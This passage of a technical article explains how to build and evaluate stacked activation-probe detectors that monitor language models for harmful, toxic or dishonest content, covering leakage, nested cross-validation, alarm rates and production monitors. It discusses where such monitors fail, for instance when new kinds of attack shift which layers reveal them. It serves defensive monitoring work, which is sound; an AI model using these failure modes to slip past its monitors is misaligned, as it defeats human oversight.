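| 1% | 0.893 | 0.873 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| 3% | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.751 | 0.676 |
| 5% | 0.691 | 0.755 | 0.666 | 0.581 |
| 10% | 0.465 | 0.688 | 0.467 | 0.418 |

For fully generated essays, the single classifier was much more fragile than the stacked detectors and fell below chance at the highest error rate. Kim and Lee's explanation is that, with stacking, errors affecting one linguistic level can't spread to the decisions made at other levels. It may also help that each level's detector outputs a probability between 0 and 1, so even a badly corrupted level can change the final logit by no more than its weight. But both explanations should also apply to revised essays, where the single classifier did better at every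 error rate.

Kim and Lee also suggest that the single classifier overfits more easily in domains with little data, but their results on clean text are again mixed. The two-stage design scored 0.020 higher on revised paper abstracts, which had 1,089 training texts. The single classifier scored 0.066 higher on fully generated abstracts, which had only 338, though the test set was very small.

The robustness argument is even weaker for network layers. A typing error can change a text's spacing features without affecting its politeness features. In a language model, the same error changes the activation at the first layer, which every later layer builds on, so it can disturb all the layer scores.

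## How the combiner overfits, and how to train it safely

A combiner overfits when it learns patterns in its training scores that don't hold for new inputs. This can happen because the scores come from detectors that were trained on the same examples, or because the combiner has too many weights for the amount of data. Tuning on the test set is a separate problem that makes a system look better than it is, even if the combiner was trained properly.

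### Training on in-sample scores

An in-sample score is a layer score for an example that the base detector trained on. Suppose a layer's activations have 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 labelled examples, half of them targets (+1) and half ordinary inputs (−1). To reproduce every label exactly, a linear probe has to satisfy 1,000 equations with 4,096 unknown weights. Unless some examples' activations are exact linear combinations of others', a solution exists whatever the labels are. A layer with no information about the label therefore gets the same perfect in-sample AUROC as a good layer.

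| | Useful layer | Useless layer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of in-sample scores | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of out-of-fold scores | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Combiner's weight, learned from in-sample scores | 1 | 1 |
| Combiner's weight, learned from out-of-fold scores | 1 | about 0 |

The in-sample scores of the useful layer and the useless layer are identical, so they give a combiner no basis for weighting one layer above the other. If the two layers' scores for new inputs are uncorrelated and have the same spread, equal weights give an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the useful layer alone. With three useless layers instead of one, AUROC falls to 0.74.

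A penalty on the probe's weights doesn't solve this. Even with the strong penalty Hazenoot and colleagues use, the in-sample scores would get about 94% of the way to the labels if the 4,096 activation values were standardised and uncorrelated. Real activation values are correlated, so the penalty has more effect in practice, but the in-sample scores are still too good.

Each training input's label has influenced the probe's weights, so the probe's score for that input is correlated with the label in a way that won't hold for new data, as *A Leakage-Free Stacked Ensemble Method for Multiclass Classification* (2026) explains. The scores are also distributed differently for training inputs and new inputs. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (2020), which describes an open-source tool that trains and stacks models automatically, gives this as a second reason to avoid in-sample scores. In the example, the useless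 layer's training scores are all exactly +1 or −1. If the probe uses the smallest weights that fit the training data, its scores for new inputs would centre on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.57.

Typical signs of overfitting are near-perfect training scores at every layer, including the earliest, and a sharp drop in performance on new data. Training the combiner on out-of-fold scores fixes this. With out-of-fold scores for 500 targets and 500 ordinary inputs, a useless layer's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so values from 0.46 to 0.54 are consistent with chance.

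*CORE-STACK+* (2026), which proposes a new stacking method, defines scores as leakage-free if each one is independent of its example's label, given the data outside the example's fold. This definition makes sense if the example's input is also held fixed, so that changing the label must not change the example's own score. Without that condition, it would rule out every useful score, because a useful score is related to the label. One way to test the code is to flip one label, rerun the base detectors with the same folds, and check that the example's out-of-fold scores stay exactly the same.

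### Too many weights for the data

A combiner with too many weights to learn can overfit even when its scores are clean. Suppose two layers each have a separation of 1.5, and their scores have a correlation of 0.95 within each class. The best weight for each layer is 0.77. With 200 examples, linear discriminant analysis estimates each weight with a standard error of about 0.57, and in about 18% of samples one of the two comes out negative. It estimates the total weight well but not how to divide it between the layers, with a standard error of 0.21 for the sum of the weights and 1.12 for their difference.

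The table gives invented weights of a plausible size from two folds, and the combined scores they produce for three inputs.

| | Weights | Layer scores 2 and 2 | Layer scores 2 and 0 | Layer scores 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold A | 1.8, −0.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Fold B | 1.2, 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The two combiners agree when the layers agree, as they nearly always do in the training data. At a correlation of 0.95, the difference between the two layers' scores has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a gap of 2 is more than six standard deviations. Unstable weights can therefore go unnoticed on familiar data and matter only when a new kind of input makes the layers disagree.

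Comparing the combiner's weights across folds also understates their instability. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the weights fitted to them differ only about half as much as weights fitted to two independent samples would.

For linear discriminant analysis, the expected loss of performance on familiar data depends on the number of weights and not on how unstable correlation makes them. If K is the number of layers, N the number of training examples (half of them targets) and d the best possible separation, the separation of the fitted combiner is approximately

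d² × √(1 − K/N) / √(d² + 4K/N).

The next table applies this to 32 layers that each have an AUROC of 0.856, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair.

| Training examples | AUROC of the fitted combination |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.836 |
| 500 | 0.863 |
| 1,000 | 0.872 |
| 2,000 | 0.877 |
| no limit | 0.881 |

With 200 examples, the combination is worse than any single layer. A plain average would reach 0.881 without any training, though this case favours averaging because all the layers are equally good.

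A penalised combiner loses much less accuracy. Hazenoot and colleagues retrained their stacked probes on random subsets of 100 sentences. The combiner for their largest model, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma, has 59 layer weights, but it still reached 93.2% accuracy on environmental sentences, compared with 94.2% when trained on 1,000. On governance, the hardest of the three topics, it reached 82.0%, compared with 86.0%. The probes also had less data in these tests, so the combiner is responsible for only part of the loss.

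More flexible combiners need stricter limits on their inputs. The manual page for AutoGluon's training command, *TabularPredictor.fit*, describes a default cap on how many base models of the same type can feed a stacked model. With fewer than 1,000 examples, the stacked model uses only the best base model of each type, and the cap rises to 12 at 50,000 examples. Linear probes on different layers are all of one type, so on a small dataset this rule would keep only one layer's probe. That is probably too strict for a penalised linear combiner but a reasonable starting point for boosted trees.

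An overfitted combiner does much better on its own training rows than on held-out ones, even when all its input scores are out-of-fold. Fewer layers, a stronger penalty, non-negative weights or more labels can fix this.

### Tuning on the test set

The best test result among ten versions of a system is partly luck, as is the best result among many layers. With 100 targets and 100 ordinary inputs, a measured AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.027. If ten systems all have a true AUROC of 0.86 and independent measurement errors, the best will score about 0.90 on average. Versions of a layer detector share the same test inputs and many of the same scores, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. But the bias grows with the number of versions, and four sets of layers, three pooling rules, five penalties and three combiners make 180.

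Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured such mistakes on 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes. Each experiment compared a correct five-fold cross-validation with one that contained a single deliberate error. Choosing the best of five model configurations by test performance raised AUROC by 0.022 on average, and choosing the best of ten raised it by 0.040. With ten configurations, AUROC was too high in 92% of datasets.

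Some of this increase is real, because the correct procedure in Roth's comparison picks a configuration at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of the effect comes from noise at typical dataset sizes. This seems too high, since the effect was still 0.039 on datasets cut to 10,000 rows, where little noise is left to exploit. It was 0.115 on datasets cut to 50 rows, so small test sets are the most vulnerable.

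It is easy to forget that the decision threshold needs tuning. Besides stacked probes, Hazenoot and colleagues tested a method that scores sentences by their similarity to learned concept directions. They normally set its threshold on a validation set. Choosing the threshold on the 500 test sentences instead raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average, and by 3.8 in the worst case. This choice would not affect AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold.

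Using the test set to make choices about the combiner usually produces no visible sign in the results. The weights can be stable and the training and test scores can agree, and the problem appears only when the system is run on new data. Making every choice on training data and using the test set only once prevents this. If there are too few examples to set some aside permanently, nested cross-validation serves the same purpose.

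### Nested cross-validation in practice

Hazenoot and colleagues provide a complete recipe. For each topic, they divide 2,000 labelled sentences into five outer folds of 400, with the same share of positive labels in each. They hold out each outer fold in turn and carry out these steps on the other 1,600 sentences:

1. Divide the 1,600 sentences into five inner folds of 320.
2. At each layer, fit a ridge probe (a linear probe with an L2 penalty) on four inner folds and score the fifth. After five rounds, every sentence has an out-of-fold score at every layer.
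3. Fit a logistic regression combiner on these scores, with one row per sentence and one column per layer.
4. Refit each layer's probe on all 1,600 sentences.
5. Score the 400 held-out sentences with the refitted probes, combine the scores, and count a sentence as positive if its probability is above 0.5.

The inner rotation provides held-out scores for training the combiner, and the outer rotation tests the whole system on sentences not used to fit it. Standardisation happens separately inside each inner and outer fold. The penalties stay fixed throughout, at 200 for the ridge probes and ten times scikit-learn's default strength for the combiner.

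Each layer needs five inner fits and one refit per outer fold, so 30 fits in total.

| Model | Layers | Probe fits per topic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 930 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 35 | 1,050 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 39 | 1,170 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59 | 1,770 |

The reported results required 44,280 probe fits across three topics and three pooling rules. For one topic and an 8-billion-parameter model, the full procedure takes only about five minutes on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card.

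The next table gives results for the pooling rule that did best on validation data for each model and topic. The embedding baseline is a logistic regression on the output of a separate model that turns each sentence into one vector. The last column gives the best published classifier for each topic, a smaller language model that other researchers trained specifically for the task.

| Topic | Stacked probes, range over four models | Always answering "no" | Embedding baseline | Specialised classifier |
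|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 94.3–95.1% | 67.1% | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| Social | 91.5–92.2% | 59.8% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Governance | 85.9–86.3% | 73.1% | 83.6% | 89.7% |

These accuracies are evidence that stacked probes work, but not that stacking improves on a probe of one good layer, because neither the main results nor the appendices include a single-layer probe for comparison. The combiner's weights are too unstable to substitute for that comparison. Hazenoot and colleagues note that finding where the signal lies would require scoring each layer separately.

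They also report a leak in their own evaluation. Their system puts each sentence inside a fixed prompt, such as a question about whether the text discusses governance. They wrote two to nine versions of this prompt for each model and topic, and compared them partly by cross-validated accuracy on the same 2,000 sentences later used for the results above. In a separate test of seven prompts on governance sentences, accuracy with last-token pooling varied by 3 to 5 percentage points. They treat this range as a limit on the bias from the leak.

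The true bias is probably much smaller, since some prompts really are better than others. At an accuracy of 86%, the standard error on 2,000 sentences is about 0.8 points. The best of nine equally good prompts would look about 1.2 points too good if their errors were independent, and less if the errors overlap, as they must when every prompt uses the same sentences. But the best environmental result is only 0.6 points below the specialised classifier, so even a small bias matters for that comparison.

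Choosing the prompt inside each outer fold would have removed the bias. The large network would still process each sentence only once per prompt, because its activations don't depend on the folds. Nine prompts and 2,000 sentences would take 18,000 runs, and all the probe fits could then use the stored activations.

A procedure that needs less compute makes one set of out-of-fold scores for all 2,000 sentences and then cross-validates only the combiner. This leaks some label information, because the scores in the combiner's training rows come from probes trained on the labels of its test rows. Roth expected this kind of leak to inflate results when stacking on out-of-fold scores, but found that the results were slightly too low on average. The leak's effect is therefore likely to be small for simple combiners, and the procedure is adequate for early experiments.

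Nested cross-validation tests a training procedure rather than a finished detector, so the builder must run steps 1 to 4 once more on all the data to get a detector for use. This takes six more fits per layer. The spread of the five outer results doesn't reliably measure their uncertainty, because the training sets overlap. In Roth's experiments, the usual 95% confidence interval, which divides the standard deviation of the fold results by √5, contained the true AUROC only 55% of the time. Leaving out the division raised this to about 87%.

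### Leaks that folds don't stop

Cross-validation assumes that a held-out example is new to everything that produces its score. **Near-duplicates** break this assumption. Suppose 10% of the examples in the 4,096-dimensional case have a copy with the same label in another fold. The probe has fitted each copy exactly, so it gives the duplicates perfect scores, and a useless layer reaches an out-of-fold AUROC of about 0.59. The combiner then gives that layer too much weight. If the same copies are also spread across the outer folds, the test won't reveal the mistake.

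When Roth copied test rows into the training data, flexible models benefited most. Decision trees gained 0.011 AUROC more than logistic regression at a duplication rate of 5%, and 0.064 more at 30%. Logistic regression had little capacity to memorise individual rows because Roth's typical dataset had only 18 features and about 1,900 rows. A linear probe with more weights than examples can memorise them easily, so it isn't safe from this problem.

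The solution is to assign whole groups to folds, so that paraphrases, turns from one conversation, passages from one document and matched pairs of prompts stay together. Bajwa and Poesio do this for matched pairs. AutoGluon has a setting for the column that identifies each group. Hazenoot and colleagues balance their folds by label but do not group sentences by source, so similar sentences from one company's reports could end up on both sides of a split. Grouping does not help if all the attacks in the data are of one kind, because the combiner can still overfit to that kind.

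Preprocessing on the full dataset can also cause leakage. Roth found that computing means and standard deviations on all the data, instead of only the training folds, changed AUROC by less than 0.001. But Roth expects the bias to grow with the ratio of features to examples. That ratio was about 0.01 in the typical dataset, and is about 4 with 4,096 activations and 1,000 examples. Fitting the scaling inside each fold takes almost no extra compute, so there is little reason to skip it.

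Steps that use the labels are more dangerous. On 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten rows, using test labels to select features raised AUROC by 0.018 on average. Picking the best layers on the full dataset before cross-validation is the same mistake. *CORE-STACK+* drops redundant base models before combining the rest. Its proof that this avoids leakage requires refitting both the selection threshold and the combining weights in each outer fold.

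**The network's training data** can cause a leak that cross-fitting the detectors won't fix, because the network itself isn't retrained. An image classifier may produce more typical activations for pictures it trained on than for new ones. If so, and the ordinary examples all come from its training set, their distances to the class means will be too small, and a threshold set on them will reject too many new pictures. A language model may also have seen a public benchmark, with its labels, during training. Sotgiu and colleagues avoided this problem by training the network on separate pictures. Builders who don't control the network's training can test on examples written after that training ended.

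Refitting the probes creates the mismatch mentioned earlier between the scores the combiner learns from and those it receives in use, which can include a difference in scale. For the useless layer in the 4,096-dimensional example, the standard deviation of scores for new inputs rises from 0.49 with 800 training examples to 0.57 with 1,000. The outer test in nested cross-validation uses refitted probes, so its results already include any harm from the mismatch.

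The alternative is to keep the probes from all the folds and average their scores. AutoGluon's *How It Works* explains that AutoGluon normally does this with its fold models. AutoGluon can also replace them with one refitted model. Its source code says that the refitted model is usually slightly less accurate but much faster, and warns that it is untested (AutoGluon keeps no validation score for it). The lower accuracy may come from giving up the averaging rather than from the mismatch. Linear probes avoid this trade-off, because averaging the scores of five probes is equivalent to using one probe with their average weights.

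### Stacked overfitting in AutoGluon

AutoGluon always trains its stacked models on out-of-fold predictions, but its developers found that stacking could still "fail drastically" and produce unreliable validation scores, a problem they call stacked overfitting.

Out-of-fold scores can reveal labels. Suppose a layer is so uninformative that its detector ignores the input and outputs the share of targets in its training data. There are 500 targets and 500 ordinary inputs, and the builder holds out one example at a time. When the held-out example is a target, 499 of the remaining 999 examples are targets, so the score is 0.4995. When it is an ordinary input, the score is 500/999, or 0.5005. Every target therefore scores lower than every ordinary input, and the layer's AUROC is 0.

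A decision tree can split the scores at 0.5 and classify all 1,000 training rows correctly. But the refitted detector outputs exactly 0.5 for every new input, so the tree has learned nothing useful. A penalised linear combiner would normally ignore such a tiny difference, but standardising the column would give it the same spread as the other columns. Giving each fold the same share of targets removes this leak. Less obvious traces of the labels can remain, and flexible combiners fit them more easily.

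AutoGluon's *Version 1.0.0* introduced dynamic stacking to prevent stacked overfitting. Before the main training run, AutoGluon trains on part of the data and checks the result on the rest, which is one ninth by default. If it detects stacked overfitting, it turns stacking off for the main run. This trial takes a quarter of the available time. Version 1.0 beat version 0.8 on 75% of benchmark tasks. Its developers mainly credit dynamic stacking and a new set of model configurations, but the 75% figure doesn't separate their effects.

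Roth's result for stacking is an average over many datasets, so it doesn't rule out serious failures on a few of them. AutoGluon's stacks are also more prone to the problem than a typical layer detector, because they can have several levels of flexible models that see the original features as well as the predictions.

Two more of AutoGluon's precautions also suit layer detectors. It can reserve some data for scoring models and setting the final weights, which the manual recommends when stacked models do much better in validation than in testing. It can also repeat the rotation with new random folds and average each example's out-of-fold scores. *AutoGluon-Tabular* reports that the averaged scores vary less and are much less likely to be overfitted. *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models* (2022) uses the same technique to reduce the difference between the scores a combiner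 receives in training and in use. The manual advises adding repeats before going far beyond ten folds, since more folds can increase overfitting.

### Checklist

1. Set aside a test set, or define the outer folds, before comparing any layers or prompts.
2. Put near-duplicates, matched pairs and passages from the same source in the same fold, and keep the share of targets equal across folds.
3. Check whether the network could have trained on the examples, and if so, collect some newer ones for the test.
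4. Choose the prompt, pooling rule, layers, penalties and threshold using only the training part of each outer fold. Fit the scaling there too.
5. Train the combiner only on out-of-fold scores.
6. Flip one label without changing the folds, and confirm that the example's own out-of-fold scores stay the same.
7. Shuffle all the labels within each group of related examples and rerun everything. The AUROC of every layer and of the whole system should be close to 0.5.
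8. Compare the combiner's AUROC on its training rows with its AUROC on the outer folds. If the gap is large, use fewer layers or a stronger penalty.
9. Compare the combiner's weights across folds. If they change sign, don't use them to judge which layers matter.
10. On held-out ordinary inputs, check that the refitted detectors' scores have about the same mean and spread as the out-of-fold scores.
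11. Run the final test once, and report how many versions of the system came before it.

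## Checking that the combiner earns its place

A combiner can be free of leakage and still do no better than one well-chosen layer. Before accepting the extra complexity, an assessor should ask for results from simpler detectors on the same data, at the false positive rate the deployed system will have. Reading more layers also takes more computation, so the gain has to be large enough to justify it.

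### Four detectors on one split

The comparison needs four detectors, all with the same network, labels, pooling rule and test examples:

1. the best single layer, chosen on validation data
2. the plain average of all the layers' standardised scores
3. the stacked combiner
4. one classifier on the concatenated activations of all the layers.

With nested cross-validation, the builder has to choose the best layer again in each outer fold.

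If averaging the detectors' scores beats the best single layer, reading several layers helps. The stack also has to beat the average, because otherwise the simpler average is the better choice. If a joint classifier beats the stack, that suggests the separate detectors discard useful information, but if it does worse, it may have had too few labels.

All four detectors should learn from the same labels. This is easy to get wrong when the combiner trains on a validation set, because the base detectors were not trained on those labels. The single-layer baseline should use the validation labels too, first to choose the layer and then to refit the detector.

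A weak baseline makes any combination look good. In their image experiments, for instance, Lee and colleagues compared all blocks with the last layer, which was often not the best one. Poor pooling can also weaken a baseline. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested six ways of pooling tokens at layer 31 of an 80-layer Llama model. The last-token probe consistently did poorly, and the three best probes all used every token. A stack of mean-pooled detectors may therefore beat a last-token probe on one layer only because of the pooling.

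Improving the detector on one layer can also help as much as adding layers. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI. They compared a small neural network that scored each token separately with the Iris Cyber Probe, a recurrent network that keeps a running summary of the conversation. Each read a single layer and flagged slightly more than 5% of harmless test conversations. The recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and the simpler one caught 83.3%. For whole conversations, the figures were 94.1% and 92.7%, so the recurrent probe was mainly better at locating the harm.

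### Why the test data can't choose the layer

Suppose 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.86, and we test them on the earlier set of 100 targets and 100 ordinary inputs, which gave a standard error of about 0.027. If the measurement errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the highest of the 32 measured AUROCs will be about 0.885 on average. A stacked detector with a true AUROC of 0.88 is better than every layer, but it would usually score slightly lower than the layer with the highest measured AUROC.

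Choosing the best single layer on validation data avoids the bias that comes from choosing it on test data. If a paper gives only test results for every layer, an assessor can still use the highest as a strict baseline. A stack that clearly beats this baseline has passed a harder test than necessary. Because the baseline is biased upward, a stack that falls just short of it may still be the better detector.

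Tuning the combination on the test set has the opposite effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined two classifiers' logits and chose the weight that let the fewest attacks through on the test set. It set only one weight, and equal weighting was almost as good for its best pair, so the bias is probably small there, but it could be large with one weight for each of 32 layers.

### Comparing two detectors on the same examples

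Two detectors tend to find the same examples difficult, so much of the luck in a test set affects both equally. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on this set, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate 95% interval.

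If both AUROCs have a standard error of 0.027 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.017. Treating the results as independent would give 0.038. A gain of 0.04 is therefore 2.3 standard errors in a paired comparison but only about one in an unpaired comparison.

Resampling should keep related examples together. Alfano and colleagues resampled 3,619 groups of related conversations instead of 6,282 individual conversations, and used the same resamples for every method. They kept the trained probes and thresholds fixed, so their standard errors don't include uncertainty from training or calibration. For a stacked detector, repeating the whole training procedure on several splits is also worthwhile, because the combiner's weights can vary so much.

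McNemar's test compares yes-or-no decisions at fixed thresholds. The table shows invented results for 500 targets.

| | Best layer catches it | Best layer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack catches it | 400 | 30 |
| Stack misses it | 15 | 55 |

The stack catches 86% of the 500 targets and the best layer catches 83%. The test uses only the 45 targets on which they disagree, of which the stack catches 30 and the best layer catches 15. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A test that treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 500 targets would give a probability of about 19%.

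The builder should run the same test on the ordinary inputs, since the stack might catch more targets only because it flags more of everything. McNemar's test assumes independent examples, so if there are several passages from each conversation, a bootstrap over conversations is safer.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.95 means that the average target score is 2.33 standard deviations above the ordinary mean. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate is at the same point, so the detector misses half the targets.

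McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result. Their chosen probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test datasets their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. The best language model they tested as a monitor caught 55%.

AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for practical use. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three language models on 1,000 harmful requests about hacking techniques and 750 harmless security questions. Besides the full AUROC, they computed a partial AUROC, which uses only the part of the curve where the false positive rate is at most 10%. If A is the area under that part, the partial AUROC is

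½ × (1 + (A − 0.005) / 0.095),

which is again 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | AUROC | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 0.962 | 0.867 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 |

The probe has the highest full AUROC but the lowest partial AUROC. The partial AUROCs have standard errors of about 0.01, so the gaps between them are not conclusive, but they show why an assessor should ask for the true positive rate at the intended false positive rate.

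### How many ordinary examples a threshold needs

A threshold for a low false positive rate depends on very few examples. With 1,000 ordinary inputs, a 1% rate means only 10 score above the threshold, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 ordinary inputs, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper limit on its true false positive rate is still 0.12%.

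An overall false-positive rate can also hide large differences between sources. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On the test set, the probe flagged 5.4% overall, but only 2.5% of the synthetic conversations, 6.9% of those from deployment and 9.6% of those from one data vendor.

### What the alarms are worth when targets are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is a target, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 targets and flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. If the false positive rate is only known to be between 0.5% and 1.8%, the share of real alarms could be anywhere from about 15% at the lower rate to about 5% at the higher one.

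This problem doesn't show up in a test set with equal numbers of targets and ordinary inputs. With 1,000 of each, the same detector would raise 900 real alarms and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be real. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets this way, which is fine for measuring true and false positive rates but doesn't measure what share of alarms would be real in use.

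A combiner helps here mainly by reducing false positives. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 95% would increase the share of alarms that are real only from 8.3% to 8.7%, while halving the false positive rate would increase it to 15%.

A second check can help much more. If a slower classifier reviews every alarm, clears 95% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 86 real and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% are real. The layer detector can then have a higher false positive rate, because a false alarm only leads to a review. The builder should compare the stack with the best layer at that higher rate, where the stack's advantage may be smaller.

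### Beaglehole and colleagues' comparison

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) offers direct evidence on combining layers of language models. Beaglehole and colleagues previously titled it *Aggregate and conquer*, and *Science* published the finished article in 2026. The results below come from the preprint.

The method fits a predictor to each layer's activations on training data. The nonlinear predictor is a recursive feature machine (RFM). It first fits a kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to training examples, and finds the directions in which small changes to the activation most affect the prediction. It then stretches the activations along those directions, refits the regression, and repeats the process several times.

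Each layer usually passes one to three scores to the combiner. The combiner trains on scores from separate validation examples, so this is stacking with a single split.

The next table shows how much combining layers changed the F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 1) compared with the best single layer using the same type of detector. Each cell lists Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order. The datasets test for harmful, toxic and dishonest content, respectively.

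| Detector → combiner | AgentHarm | ToxicChat | TruthGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic → logistic | +0.156, +0.015, +0.023 | +0.073, +0.046, +0.029 | +0.002, 0.000, +0.014 |
| Linear → linear | +0.015, +0.156, +0.041 | +0.039, +0.020, +0.038 | −0.003, −0.001, +0.014 |
| RFM → linear | +0.001, −0.003, +0.052 | +0.079, +0.047, +0.078 | +0.009, −0.004, +0.007 |
| RFM → RFM | −0.125, −0.017, −0.016 | +0.156, +0.065, +0.078 | −0.011, −0.011, −0.006 |

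Combining layers helped on ToxicChat in every case and made almost no difference on TruthGen. The nonlinear combiner did worse than the best single layer in six of nine comparisons. It fell furthest behind on AgentHarm, where Beaglehole and colleagues used the same examples for training and validation. If the combiner learned from in-sample scores there, overfitting could explain the gap.

Some of the large gains from combining layers come from weak baselines. On AgentHarm with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, combining layers raised logistic regression from 0.564 to 0.720, but a single-layer RFM reached 0.814, and the best combination of any kind reached 0.815. Across all nine cases, the best combination's gain over the best single-layer detector ranged from −0.003 to +0.081, with the largest gains on ToxicChat.

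These results support trying a linear combiner, but they don't show whether its weights need to be learned, because the comparison doesn't include a plain average of the layers or a joint classifier. F1 also depends on the threshold and on how common targets are in the test set, so a higher F1 doesn't necessarily mean fewer false alarms.

### Layers in production systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* provides the strongest production evidence for reading many layers, though its probes are joint classifiers, not stacks. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a separate language model classifier. The final logit weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

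The researchers ran this system on real traffic for a month without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, 9 of every 50 refusals would be correct. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one classifier on every exchange. These figures are for the two-stage system as a whole, so they don't measure how much the extra layers contribute.

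Other recent systems use a single layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a middle layer and reports better performance than language model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases to a larger model reduced errors further, though the error bars are wide. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers on validation data and kept one.

Adding a different kind of detector may help more than adding another layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped the most attacks. McKenzie and colleagues also improved on their probe by averaging its score with a language model's, even when the language model alone was worse than the probe. A builder who can add only one detector should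 test a small text classifier alongside the stack.

### Running costs

The language model computes its activations anyway, and even linear probes on every layer add very little arithmetic. A linear combiner adds only one multiplication per layer.

Moving the activations can take more resources than scoring them. In a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, stored at two bytes per number, the layers together produce 1.3 megabytes per token. A service that scores 10,000 tokens per second on a separate device would have to transfer about 0.16 gigabytes per second for one layer, 1 gigabyte for six and 13 gigabytes for all 80.

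Scoring each layer on the device that computes it avoids most of this traffic, because only one number per layer has to leave the device. With mean pooling, the system can keep a running total of each layer's scores and discard the activations. A linear joint probe can work the same way, since its score is a sum of contributions from each layer. A nonlinear joint reader generally needs the activations, or a compressed version of them, in one place.

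Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that most tools for reading activations are meant for offline research and don't run inside the engines that handle live traffic. Those engines process many requests together, so Khatri's library matches each row of activations to the right request and token. It can run a probe inline, so it can stop a request before the next token, or asynchronously, which adds no delay to the response but may raise the alarm too late. An inline probe can have a time limit, after which the system either lets the request continue or blocks it. A stacked detector also needs a rule for missing scores, because its combiner takes a score from every layer as input.

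Alfano and colleagues measured the overhead of their probe, which has about 350,000 parameters and reads one layer. They served Beam on four GPUs to 64 simultaneous users, and released each token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of these GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower than without the probe.

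Some of that overhead comes from waiting for a score before releasing each token. A stacked detector also waits only once per token, so its overhead may grow more slowly than the number of layers. Running the one-layer and multi-layer versions on the same hardware under the expected load would show how much delay the extra layers add, which can then be compared with how many more targets they catch.

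## When the data change after training

So far, most tests have used training and test examples from the same sources. After deployment, users send new kinds of ordinary input and attackers invent new attacks. These changes are a particular risk for a trained combiner because its weights depend on which layers revealed the targets in the training data.

### Why clean folds don't help

Random folds put the same kinds of target in both the training and the test data. Cross-validation therefore measures how well a detector recognises new examples of familiar kinds, however carefully the builder prevents leakage.

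Suppose all the training targets are of one kind, with a separation of 2 at an early layer and 0.5 at a late one. If the two scores are uncorrelated within each class, the best weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the combination has an AUROC of 0.93. Cross-validation will estimate this figure correctly. If a new kind of target then appears with the two separations swapped, the same weights give an AUROC of only 0.75, although the late layer alone would reach 0.92. Using the best single layer from training would be even worse, because the builder would have chosen the early layer, whose AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.64.

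Ordinary inputs can change too. If their combined score rises by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate will flag 3.4% of them. When targets are rare, this is fairly easy to notice because the share of all inputs flagged is close to the false positive rate. The builder can reset the threshold using recent traffic. A fall in the true positive rate can't be noticed this way, because nobody sees the targets that the detector misses.

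### Weights from the wrong attack

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023) combined three kinds of base detector for image classification: the Mahalanobis score, local intrinsic dimensionality and a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine learns a boundary around the activations of ordinary training pictures, and scores a new picture by its position relative to that boundary. They applied each detector to four layers of a DenseNet network and combined the resulting 12 scores by logistic regression. The ordinary class included pictures with random noise as well as clean ones, so a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every altered picture.

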